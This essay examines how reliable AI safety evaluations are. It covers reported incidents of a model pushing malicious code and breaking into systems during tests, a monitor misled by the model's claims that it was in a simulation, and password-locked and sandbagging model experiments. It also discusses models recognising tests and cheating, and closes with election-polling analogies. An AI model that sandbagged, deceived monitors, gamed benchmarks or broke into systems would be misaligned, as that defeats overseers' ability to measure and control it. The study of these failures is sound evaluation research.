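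Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognized the test. A model that recognizes a test might behave well because it expects someone to be checking, or badly because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Anthropic's replication gives some evidence that recognition can worsen behavior, so a lower rate of bad behavior in a simulation could mean only that the model was less sure it was in one.

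### A choice like the one over GPT-4o

Anthropic's investigation also found a decision similar to OpenAI's in 2025. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible and one without. It left the exercises out of the second version partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it.

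Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers gave more of these exercises to a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1.

Both companies gave more weight to strong evidence that people liked the product than to a faint warning about how it behaved. A rule giving such warnings priority might have changed both decisions, so the two failures plausibly share a cause. The similarity does not show that OpenAI's fix failed, because Anthropic had made no such fix. Anthropic's failure would also have been harder to catch, since the warning was small enough to be due to chance.

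After the incidents, Anthropic added the impossible exercise, the escape test and a scenario based on the Hugging Face attack to its standard pre-release testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. The company has added explicit limits in prompts, checks that environments are sealed, and monitoring that can intervene during a run. AISI no longer allows internet access by default. These measures address the known gaps, but Anthropic thinks its tests probably have others.

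### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has published a series of judgments about the risk that a misaligned model contributes to a catastrophe, starting with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

| Date | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
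| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 also lists more general uncertainties. Models might have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes, recognize tests more often, or change suddenly as they grow.

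The earlier ratings concerned different models, and Mythos 5 could be riskier than Opus 4.6, so the change to "low" does not by itself show that the earlier ratings were wrong. Anthropic had already warned in April that it would need to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. The category's name had also changed, from "sabotage" to "misalignment in high-stakes settings", so the ratings may not measure quite the same thing.

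When Anthropic rated Opus 4.6's risk as "very low" in February, it did not know that an early version of the model had broken into other people's systems in January. It discovered the incident in August. Anthropic might have given the same rating had it known, because it found the incident no more severe than the other three and saw no sign in any of them of goals beyond the assigned task. Nobody can check the rating directly, because "very low" has no number attached and the absence of a catastrophe is consistent with a higher rating too.

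### The eleven-month classifier gap

Another rating in the August report changed retroactively. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not cover the company's contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

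The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had previously missed the gap and, when disclosing it, raised its past risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". The Next Web adds that people inside the company disagreed about the change.

This is an evaluation failure in the strict sense, because later evidence about the same system led Anthropic to change a past conclusion. Anthropic had rated the risk one step too low on its scale because the rating depended on safeguard classifiers that were not running for some users. Finding the error required checking whether the classifiers were on, since no test of the model's capabilities or behavior would have revealed it.

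Monitoring was a second safeguard that looked weaker soon after the August report, which states that it and other measures would probably mitigate several kinds of catastrophic harm. In September, Anthropic tested part of the monitoring on the earlier incidents. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written claims that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too. When researchers hid those claims, it flagged about 50%. The monitor caught the other two incidents tested, and newly built blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of conduct.

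Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) argues that mistakes at least this bad were to be expected, but that Anthropic's decision to disclose them was surprising. If so, a company that reports few failures may just be less open about its failures.

### A good record as evidence of safety

The August report also uses past experience to reassure. It argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its current models, where "pervasive" means present across situations and not only in particular ones. The argument has four parts:

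- Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes it unlikely.
- Experiments with deliberately harmful training make it somewhat unlikely.
- The particular training that the models received is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- Tests of the models' alignment make it unlikely.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 had already used "experience with prior models" as an argument. The reasoning is that the next model probably has no severe hidden misalignment because past models had none. This is the pessimistic induction in reverse, so it should have to meet the same standards.

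A change of method weakens the evidence from past successes as much as the evidence from past failures. By Roush's reasoning, a change in training weakens the inference from well-behaved models to their successors. A developer that dismisses old failures because its methods have improved cannot rely on old successes either, unless it explains why the change removed the causes of failure and left the causes of success in place.

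Anthropic's replication shows how predicting a model's behavior from earlier models can go wrong. Four models from the 4.6 to 4.8 generations took severely harmful actions in 27% of runs on average. Predicting a similar rate for Mythos 5 would have been wrong by a factor of three, although the same prediction would have been fairly accurate for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

A good record also depends on how well people have looked. Suppose that the chance of severe hidden misalignment is *p* for each model and that an audit would detect it with probability *d*. The chance that audits of *n* independent models all come back clean is

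(1 − *dp*)ⁿ

Ten clean audits with perfect detection rule out values of *p* above 26% at 95% confidence. If the audits would catch only half of the cases (*d* = 0.5), they rule out only values above 52%. Real models from one developer share data and methods, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten independent models would. The incident that stayed hidden from January to August and the eleven-month classifier gap are reasons not to assume that *d* is close to one.

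Two of Anthropic's four arguments, the record of earlier models and the tests of current ones, also share a weakness because both rely on Anthropic's ability to recognize misalignment. If its audits have a blind spot, both arguments fail, so together they provide less support than two independent arguments would.

Pervasive misalignment should be easier to notice than misalignment confined to rare situations, because every use of a model is a chance to see it. The incidents occurred in a narrow setting and do not directly contradict Anthropic's claim about pervasive misalignment. They bear more on the report's separate claim that the expected harm from hidden misalignment in particular contexts is low. Anthropic also concludes only "unlikely" from the record of earlier models, and reaches "very unlikely" by combining that record with other evidence. The record is reasonable supporting evidence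 against a pervasive fault, but poor evidence against a fault that appears only in unusual conditions.

### METR's reviews of the reports

METR has reviewed these arguments from outside, with varying access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the section of the August report that contains the argument from earlier models. They call their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. With this kind of review, outside reviewers can test whether the reasoning is consistent, but they cannot establish whether Anthropic's record of its earlier models is complete.

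METR has been more critical of the separate argument about automated research, the risk that AI speeds up research in dangerous ways. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. METR had extensive access to private data when it reviewed the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic may therefore have been right about the overall risk but wrong about whether its models had crossed the threshold that triggers precautions.

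METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic extended its conclusion to future models only within a specified scope. Stating the scope in advance lets outsiders see when the old evidence no longer covers a new model. By February 2026, Anthropic had committed to writing a new sabotage report for every frontier model that exceeded the capabilities of Opus 4.5.

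### Predicted and observed rates of misbehavior

Williams and colleagues tested at OpenAI whether one model's behavior predicts the next one's. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model counted misbehavior in these replies, which gave a forecast for the new model. After the new model was released, they graded real conversations with it in the same way.

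For GPT-5.4, they forecast rates for 20 kinds of misbehavior and fixed the forecasts before looking at the results, though after the model's release. The table gives eight of the 20, as cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
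| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Some forecasts were very accurate. Lying about tools more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Across all 20 behaviors, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5.

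Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 gives almost the same median error as the simulation. Williams and colleagues had expected their forecasts to be more accurate than this assumption overall, but they were not. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors. These included eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and three of the nine whose rates changed less.

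These figures partly support reasoning from earlier models. For a typical kind of misbehavior, the old rate predicted the new one fairly well. But more than half of the rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 within one step of the series, and extremist content became about five times as common, so an evaluator who relied on the old rates would have missed the changes that most needed attention.

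All five of the simulation's forecasts that were wrong by more than a factor of two were too low, while its largest overestimate was by a factor of about 1.5. One of the five was for emotional reliance, a concern that OpenAI had raised after the GPT-4o withdrawal and had since begun to measure. The forecast was below the previous model's rate, but the true rate was about two and a half times the previous model's. Five cases from one release cannot establish a general bias, but they suggest leaving more room above a forecast than below it.

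The simulation outperformed one of OpenAI's traditional evaluations, which uses prompts that had previously provoked misbehavior. Across three releases, a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the traditional evaluation. However, nobody can identify these cases in advance. Over all 27 cases, the scores were 20 (74%) and 16 (59%), so the advantage an evaluator could expect beforehand is smaller.

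After seeing the results, Williams and colleagues corrected two mistakes that had favored their own method. They had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and had made an error in the estimates based on difficult prompts. After the corrections, their method beat those estimates on six of nine behaviors, down from eight.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) traces most of the largest forecasting errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. It estimates that without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed the difference it suspects mattered most, and forecasts for later models can show whether the fix worked, because the developer commits to a number and then observes the outcome. Few evaluation methods allow such a direct test of a revision.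 The company reports that it has started to use the method alongside its other checks.

Outsiders can do something similar, but less accurately. When Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative data are often available only to the companies that built the models.

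The method is least informative about rare, severe failures, since one that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The forecasts for ChatGPT also cover only a model's next reply, while the runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. For longer work, Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the files and services that an AI agent encounters. With enough information about the original setting, the imitation was so realistic that a model asked to pick out the real run chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing.

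## Experiments in which the right answer was known

When an evaluation finds nothing wrong with a model, outsiders usually can't tell whether there was anything to find. Researchers can remove that doubt by planting a capability or a flaw in a model and checking whether an evaluation finds it. Because they know which models have it, they can count both misses and false alarms. The same count isn't possible from the record of real failures, because that record leaves out every miss that is still undiscovered.

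Planting measures how often evaluators miss a given cause of failure, which is *mᵢ* in the earlier formula. It provides no information about *pᵢ*, how often the cause arises, because the researchers decide how many flawed models to make.

### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained language models to use a skill only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the models answered like a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to recover the skill without using the password. Each model's score with the password showed how much skill there was to recover.

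Most of the locked models had about seven billion parameters and came from the Deepseek and Mistral families. The main way of unlocking them was fine-tuning, which means training a model further, here on examples of good answers:

| Task | Problems | Examples that recovered most of the skill | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Often one | Close to the password score |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | Often one | Close to the password score |
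| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | Few | Well below the password score |
| Multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 15,439 | A few hundred | Close to the password score |

Poor examples limited the recovery, even when there were many of them. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama but often scored far below what they achieved with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of evaluations like Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used answers from an earlier Claude to draw out dangerous knowledge.

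Evaluators who have no good examples can still use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. It recovered most of the hidden skill on both coding tasks, but only if the locked model's ordinary answers were already good enough. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak model and seldom produced a correct answer to reward. Evaluators would face the same difficulty with abilities that no human knows how to demonstrate.

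### Why fine-tuning worked better than prompting or steering

In 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues' Elicitation Game compared more techniques on ordinary password-locked models and on a tougher "circuit-broken" kind, whose internal processing also changes when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden skill from both kinds. Activation steering, which adds a chosen signal to a model's internal activity as it runs, failed on the circuit-broken models. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the skill from those models.

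A likely reason is that fine-tuning requires the least knowledge of why the model underperforms. Prompting works only if the evaluator happens to find wording that brings out the skill, and steering works only if they can find an internal signal that separates good answers from bad ones. Fine-tuning adjusts the model until it gives good answers, and a small adjustment is enough because a locked model can already produce them. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice exam needed more examples because a single letter carries much less information than a whole program.

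Later researchers have tried to make both the techniques and the tests harder to fool. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) looks for the parts of a model that suppress a skill by comparing suppressed answers with honest ones. Using the password to get the honest answers would defeat the purpose, so the evaluators write the beginning of the model's answer themselves, which recovers part of the skill. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that the earlier models are so easy to unlock that success with them mostly shows how weak their locks were.

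### The AI Security Institute's sandbagging games

Recovering a hidden skill is easier than deciding whether a model was hiding one. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested both at AISI in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password. A second team of investigators had to identify those two. The game had a trial round with simple models and a final round with five harder ones. The final round had two phases, and the investigators could train the models only in the second.

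| Round | Methods | Time | Sandbaggers caught | Benign models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Reading transcripts, prompting | 40 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Final, phase one | The same, plus deception probes | 160 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Final, phase two | Fine-tuning added | 80 person-hours | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

In phase one, the investigators wrote that they were confident that only one model, Cedar, should be deployed, but Cedar was a sandbagger. They put the chance that each of the three benign models was sandbagging above 90%. One of these, Yew, was a copy of the model they were using as a trusted reference, with extra layers that only made it look larger. The investigators expected a larger model to be more capable, so Yew's ordinary mistakes looked deliberate. An automated transcript reader treated another benign model's accuracy of 49.9% as a sign of careful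 calibration.

Prompting caused most of the wrong predictions. The investigators expected the right prompt to improve a sandbagger much more than a benign model, but benign models often improved as much, sometimes in response to apparently irrelevant text. Deception probes, which detect signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity, correctly pointed to Cedar, but the investigators didn't trust them enough to act on the results, partly because harmless habits such as double negatives also triggered them.

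In phase two, fine-tuning on a single correct answer raised Cedar's scores so much that the investigators' estimate of the probability that it was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. But their estimate for Oak, the other sandbagger, fell from 93% to 49%. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and the investigators ran out of time to train it on those. They trained it on two other tests, saw no improvement in its hacking, and classified it as benign. A later analysis found that training on one hacking example would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, probably enough to expose it.

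The revision therefore corrected one miss and introduced another. The schedule was partly responsible, since the better method could have caught Oak if the investigators had had time to apply it fully. Real evaluators also work to deadlines, so a miss rate measured under ideal conditions would understate theirs. The classifications also depended on sharp cutoffs. A benign model called Maple counted as correctly cleared because its estimate fell to 49%, below the limit of 50%, while Oak counted as missed with the same estimate.

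Each round had two sandbaggers, which is far too few to estimate a detection rate reliably. Catching one of the two gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 99% for the true rate. Taylor and colleagues therefore present the games as a way to find weaknesses and decline to estimate detection rates from them.

They advise using training to remove any sandbagging, without first trying to prove that it exists. Training on one correct example from a test recovered all the hidden performance on that test in both sandbaggers. But training can also add skill the model lacked. Oak gained about 35 points, much more than the 13 points that the password restored, and several models learned to win at tic-tac-toe by repeating the moves in the example. For a safety decision, this error at least tends to overstate the risk.

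### Old techniques on new planted flaws

Taylor and colleagues also tried several techniques that had worked on other planted models, some of them only after the game:

| Technique | Earlier result | Result on Cedar and Oak |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples from the same test | Recovered most of the hidden skill | Recovered all of it in both models |
| Fine-tuning on examples from other tests | Often unlocked other subjects too | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
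| Training the model not to refuse requests | Recovered hidden skill | No improvement |
| Adding random noise to the model | Roughly doubled the scores of models told to underperform | Raised scores by about 9% where the models sandbagged and 4% where they did not |
| Reading transcripts | Caught one of two sandbaggers in the trial | Found nothing suspicious about Cedar and raised false alarms about benign models |

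Only the most direct technique fully kept its effectiveness. Earlier researchers had trained on material much closer to the tests, which partly explains the result for refusal training. Even so, an evaluator who applied the earlier models' miss rates to Cedar and Oak would have been badly wrong for most of these techniques. The miss rate depended on the flaw as well as the method.

None of these experiments compares an evaluator's first method with its revised method on both the original flaw and a new one. AISI's games come closest. The investigators used transcript reading and prompting on two sets of flaws, and added fine-tuning for the second set. They also tried fine-tuning on the trial models, but by then they knew which of those were sandbagging. Nobody tested the revised method on a third set that its designers had never seen, which would be the best test of whether the revision worked.

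### Looking for a hidden objective

Planted flaws can test evaluations of conduct too. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. The exercise included no benign models, so it can't show how often such teams would raise false alarms. AISI added benign models to its own exercises for this reason, and false alarms were the investigators' most common error.

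*AuditBench* (2026) extends the approach to 56 models with various planted behaviors and replaces the human investigators with an AI agent. Some tools that did well when tested alone did not improve the agent's results. An evaluator could therefore improve one part of a method and still miss as many flaws as before. The agent did best with tools that used other models to write varied questions for the suspect model, although tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped.

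*AuditBench* also found that auditing success depended greatly on how the researchers had planted a behavior. Models trained on written documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, and extra training against confessing made models even harder to audit. A single miss rate for auditing would therefore mostly reflect the mix of models in the collection.

### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

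A planted flaw might be easier to find than one that arose by accident. Greenblatt and colleagues give three reasons to think so:

- A password-locked model can follow one simple rule, whereas a real model might hide a skill for complicated reasons that depend on the situation.
- The researchers trained the skill into the model shortly before locking it, so the skill may be unusually close to the surface.
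- The locked model imitates a weaker one that had itself learned to attempt the task, so it probably produces more partly successful answers for reinforcement learning to reward.

They tested part of this concern with a toy task, locking some small models from the start of training and others only at the end. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but still only a small number. This is some evidence that fine-tuning can still remove a deeper lock, though the models had only 18 million parameters and performed simple operations on short lists of numbers.

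Planted flaws can also be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbaggers directly, so the models never had to reason about whether to underperform. A real sandbagger might have to work this out in its written reasoning, where a monitor could see it. But it might also notice attempts to draw out its abilities and resist them. Taylor and colleagues therefore think password-locked models may be easier to unlock than real sandbaggers, even if they are harder to detect.

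*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* responds with stricter requirements. A planted model has to keep withholding its knowledge when evaluators try to draw it out, and the researchers have to show that the knowledge is still there. Otherwise evaluators might try to recover knowledge that training had erased.

Better planted models reduce the problem but can't remove it, because nobody has a confirmed set of natural sandbaggers to compare them with. Failures on planted flaws are therefore more informative than successes, since a method that misses Cedar can miss a sandbagger, but might still miss the next one even if it catches Cedar. Miss rates are also better evidence about the kinds of flaws planted in the experiment than about flaws in general.

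### How often models recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can change the behavior an evaluation is meant to measure, so old error rates may no longer apply even if the evaluators haven't changed their method.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested whether models could tell test transcripts from real ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* adds that most of the models overestimated their own accuracy, and that newer models were no better at judging theirs.

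Recognition of tests has since become more common in actual evaluations. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn recalls that Claude 3.7 Sonnet spontaneously mentioned being tested in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases, and a summary of the talk reports a rise from 2% to 20.6%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that test awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months. These Chinese models include Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

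Models can develop this ability without being trained for it. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that OpenAI's o3 and newer models reasoned more about their situation as reinforcement learning made them more capable. Evaluators should therefore expect awareness to keep changing from one model to the next.

Counting how often models write that they are being tested gives only a lower limit on how often they recognize a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* points out that Claude Mythos behaved as if it knew it was in a test without any sign of this in its written reasoning. Anthropic now also examines models' internal activity. By that measure, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*,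 cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the model's choices changed. Without that information, readers can't tell from the 43% whether the audit made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### Whether recognition changes behavior

Several experiments have changed what a model believes about its situation and measured the effect:

| Change | Model | Effect |
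|---|---|---|
| Suppress an internal signal linked to being tested | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Misaligned behavior rose from 0% to between 1% and 9% |
| Add a line about being part of a benchmark | Claude Fable 5.1 | Cheating fell from 57% to 53% |
| Add the same line | Claude Fable 5.2 | Cheating fell from 34% to 7% |
| State that the model is being evaluated | OpenAI models | No significant change |
| State a correct or incorrect purpose for the test | OpenAI models | Large changes in opposite directions |

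The Sonnet 4.5 figures come from Longterm Wiki's summary of Anthropic's work. They suggest that awareness had been hiding some misbehavior, but interfering with a model's internal activity can have other effects.

The Fable figures come from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which reports a quick experiment on one deliberately tempting task, and peralice calls the experiment very tentative. Fable 5.2 had looked unusually honest on a set of such tasks, cheating in roughly 10% of runs compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, but it still cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system. An evaluator who had run the experiment only on Fable 5.1 would have concluded that awareness made a difference of about four points, when the difference for the next version was 27 points.

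OpenAI's paper *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests, whereas the usual worry is that models behave better when they recognize a test. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrongly stated what the test was measuring. For example, a model might treat a restriction as a puzzle to solve when the evaluators wanted to see whether it would stop.

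OpenAI found that merely mentioning an evaluation had no significant effect, which seems to conflict with the result for Fable 5.2. But in the added line, peralice also told the model that the benchmark measured "agent behaviour", which hints at the purpose of the test. Both results are therefore compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's view that a model's idea of the purpose matters more than the fact of being tested. Differences between the companies' models could also explain the conflict.

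Recognizing a test can also distort a model's capability scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, and then decrypted the answers. Its score in those cases overstated its ability to search the web.

### What awareness does to an old error rate

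Let *a* be the share of test runs in which a model recognizes the test, *r*₁ its rate of misbehavior in those runs, and *r*₀ its rate in the others. The test then measures

*a r*₁ + (1 − *a*)*r*₀

If the model behaves in ordinary use as it does in tests it fails to recognize, the measured rate differs from the rate in ordinary use by *a*(*r*₁ − *r*₀). With Fable 5.2's rates, where *r*₁ is 7% and *r*₀ is 34%, a model that recognizes 10% of its tests will have a measured rate of 31.3%. If its successor has the same two rates but recognizes 50% of its tests, the measured rate will fall to 20.5%. The successor would look about a third safer even though it behaves the same in ordinary use.

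An evaluator could correct for this error if it were stable, but both of its parts change. The share *a* has been rising, and the difference *r*₁ − *r*₀ was probably negative for Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5.2 but may have been positive for the models in OpenAI's study. A correction based on one model could therefore be too small for the next or have the wrong sign.

The more promising remedies measure the gap between safety tests and real use for each model, or make tests harder to recognize. OpenAI has begun to track this gap. Longterm Wiki reports that the company found much less awareness of being tested in tests based on real ChatGPT conversations than in its usual pre-release tests. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use. Data from real use are the most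 direct check, but they become available for a new model only after people have started to rely on it.

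## What happened in other fields after methods were revised

Nobody has yet followed an AI evaluation method through several revisions while knowing the right answer each time. Election polling, weapons intelligence, tests of image classifiers and hurricane forecasting have longer histories, in which people found an error, changed their methods and later learned how well the change had worked. Only the hurricane forecasts improved steadily.

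### Election polls

In 2016, US polls led most people to expect Hillary Clinton to beat Donald Trump. *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2023), a review for the pollsters' professional association, found that the national polls were nearly right. They showed Clinton ahead by about three points, and she won the popular vote by two. The damaging errors were in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, where polls showed her narrowly ahead but Trump won.

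Some of the error was beyond the pollsters' control. About 13% of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania chose a candidate in the final week, and they favored Trump by wide margins. But many state polls contained too many college graduates, who answer surveys more readily and were more likely to support Clinton.

Pollsters correct this kind of imbalance by weighting, which multiplies each group's answers by the group's share of the electorate divided by its share of the sample. Suppose graduates are 55% of a sample but 40% of the electorate, and Clinton has the support of 55% of graduates and 45% of everyone else. She leads by one point before weighting and trails by two after it. Weighting works only if, within each group, the people who answer vote like those who don't.

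By 2020, most pollsters had made the correction. *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues, 2022) found that 92% of the late state polls that disclosed their weighting had adjusted for education. The polls still overstated support for Democrats. The task force ruled out education weighting and late decisions as causes, and suspected that Republicans who answered polls were less loyal to Trump than Republicans who didn't. Nobody could confirm this without knowing how the people who didn't respond had voted.

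Pasek, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling*, recalculated the polling errors for several elections, using the same method for each. They compared each candidate's lead in polls from the last two weeks before each election with the actual result. The last column shows which party the polls favored on average.

| Election | Average miss, all races | Average lean, all races |
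|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5.2 points | 3.1 points toward Democrats |
| 2018 midterms | – | 0.1 points toward Democrats |
| 2020 | 5.3 points | 4.6 points toward Democrats |
| 2022 midterms | – | 0.6 points toward Republicans |
| 2024 | 3.3 points | 2.7 points toward Democrats |

Between 2016 and 2020, pollsters largely removed a known cause of error, yet the average miss did not shrink.

### Weighting by recalled vote

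Pollsters next corrected their polls by asking people how they had voted in the last election, then weighting the answers to match that election's result. This directly addresses a shortage of Trump voters, whatever their education. *Weighting Polls on Party Affiliation and Past Vote* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that almost 70% of national polls in 2024 weighted by party or past vote.

Pasek and colleagues tested the idea on raw data from pollsters. Without weights, the polls leaned toward Democrats by an average of 8.6 points. Demographic weights reduced the lean to 5.5 points, and adding the 2020 vote to the weights reduced it to 3.4. This is good evidence that the correction helped in 2024, but much of the error remained.

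The change in methods also made polls more alike. The typical spread between polls of the same swing state fell from 3.5 points in 2016 to 2.3 in 2024. Pasek and colleagues attributed the agreement to similar methods and found no sign that pollsters were copying one another's results. They warned that similar methods can miss the same things, and that weighting to an old election can "hard-code past electoral composition into a poll."

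The 2026 midterms tested the correction without Trump on the ballot. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, concludes that polls got the direction of the election right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, finds that Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points since 1998. Polls of the national House vote had Democrats ahead by about nine points, and they were on course to win by about 14. Morris calls this the first underestimate of Democrats since 2012, although the table shows a small one in 2022.

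Democrats did better than their polls in 18 of 22 Senate races, including by almost ten points in Georgia. In six closely contested Senate races, pollsters' average errors ranged from 2.10 points for the New York Times and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson (Stevenson, 2026, *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*). Every miss above five points understated the Democrat.

### Whether the correction caused the next error

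In *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, Rothschild (2026) raises the possibility that pollsters' efforts to correct their old errors contributed to their error on the midterms.

Nuttycombe and Foley argue in *Total Recall Bias* that weighting polls by recalled vote can introduce error because some disappointed Trump voters no longer say they voted for him. Suppose 100 people split evenly between Trump and Harris in 2024, and the only change since is that one Trump voter now supports the Democrats and claims to have voted for Harris. The Democrats now lead 51 to 49. A perfect sample would contain 49 people who recall voting for Trump, and weighting them up to 50 would turn that lead into a tie. Nuttycombe and Foley estimated before the election that this error was making a standard national poll about two points too unfavorable to Democrats, or one point on a more cautious estimate.

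The other involves turnout. Pollsters have to predict which respondents will vote, and Morris thinks mistakes in these predictions explain most of the 2026 miss. The models that relied most on people's voting history seem to have done worst. Morris's own poll matched all adults to the 2024 result, a narrow Trump win. The respondents who said they would definitely vote had backed Harris by 5.2 points in 2024, almost exactly her margin among people who turned out in 2026. They favored Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14.

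That is evidence against blaming weighting by recalled vote, and Morris and Nir (2026) also defend the method in *How the polls underestimated the Democrats*. But the evidence comes mainly from one pollster's data, and Morris acknowledges that the comparison cannot rule out every kind of missing respondent. The timing fits both explanations. Pew Research Center's *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote* explains that Pew adopted the method in June 2025, after polls had underestimated Trump again. By that November, polls were understating Democrats, according to RealClearPolling's *How Polls Undercounted Democratic Support on Tuesday* (2025).

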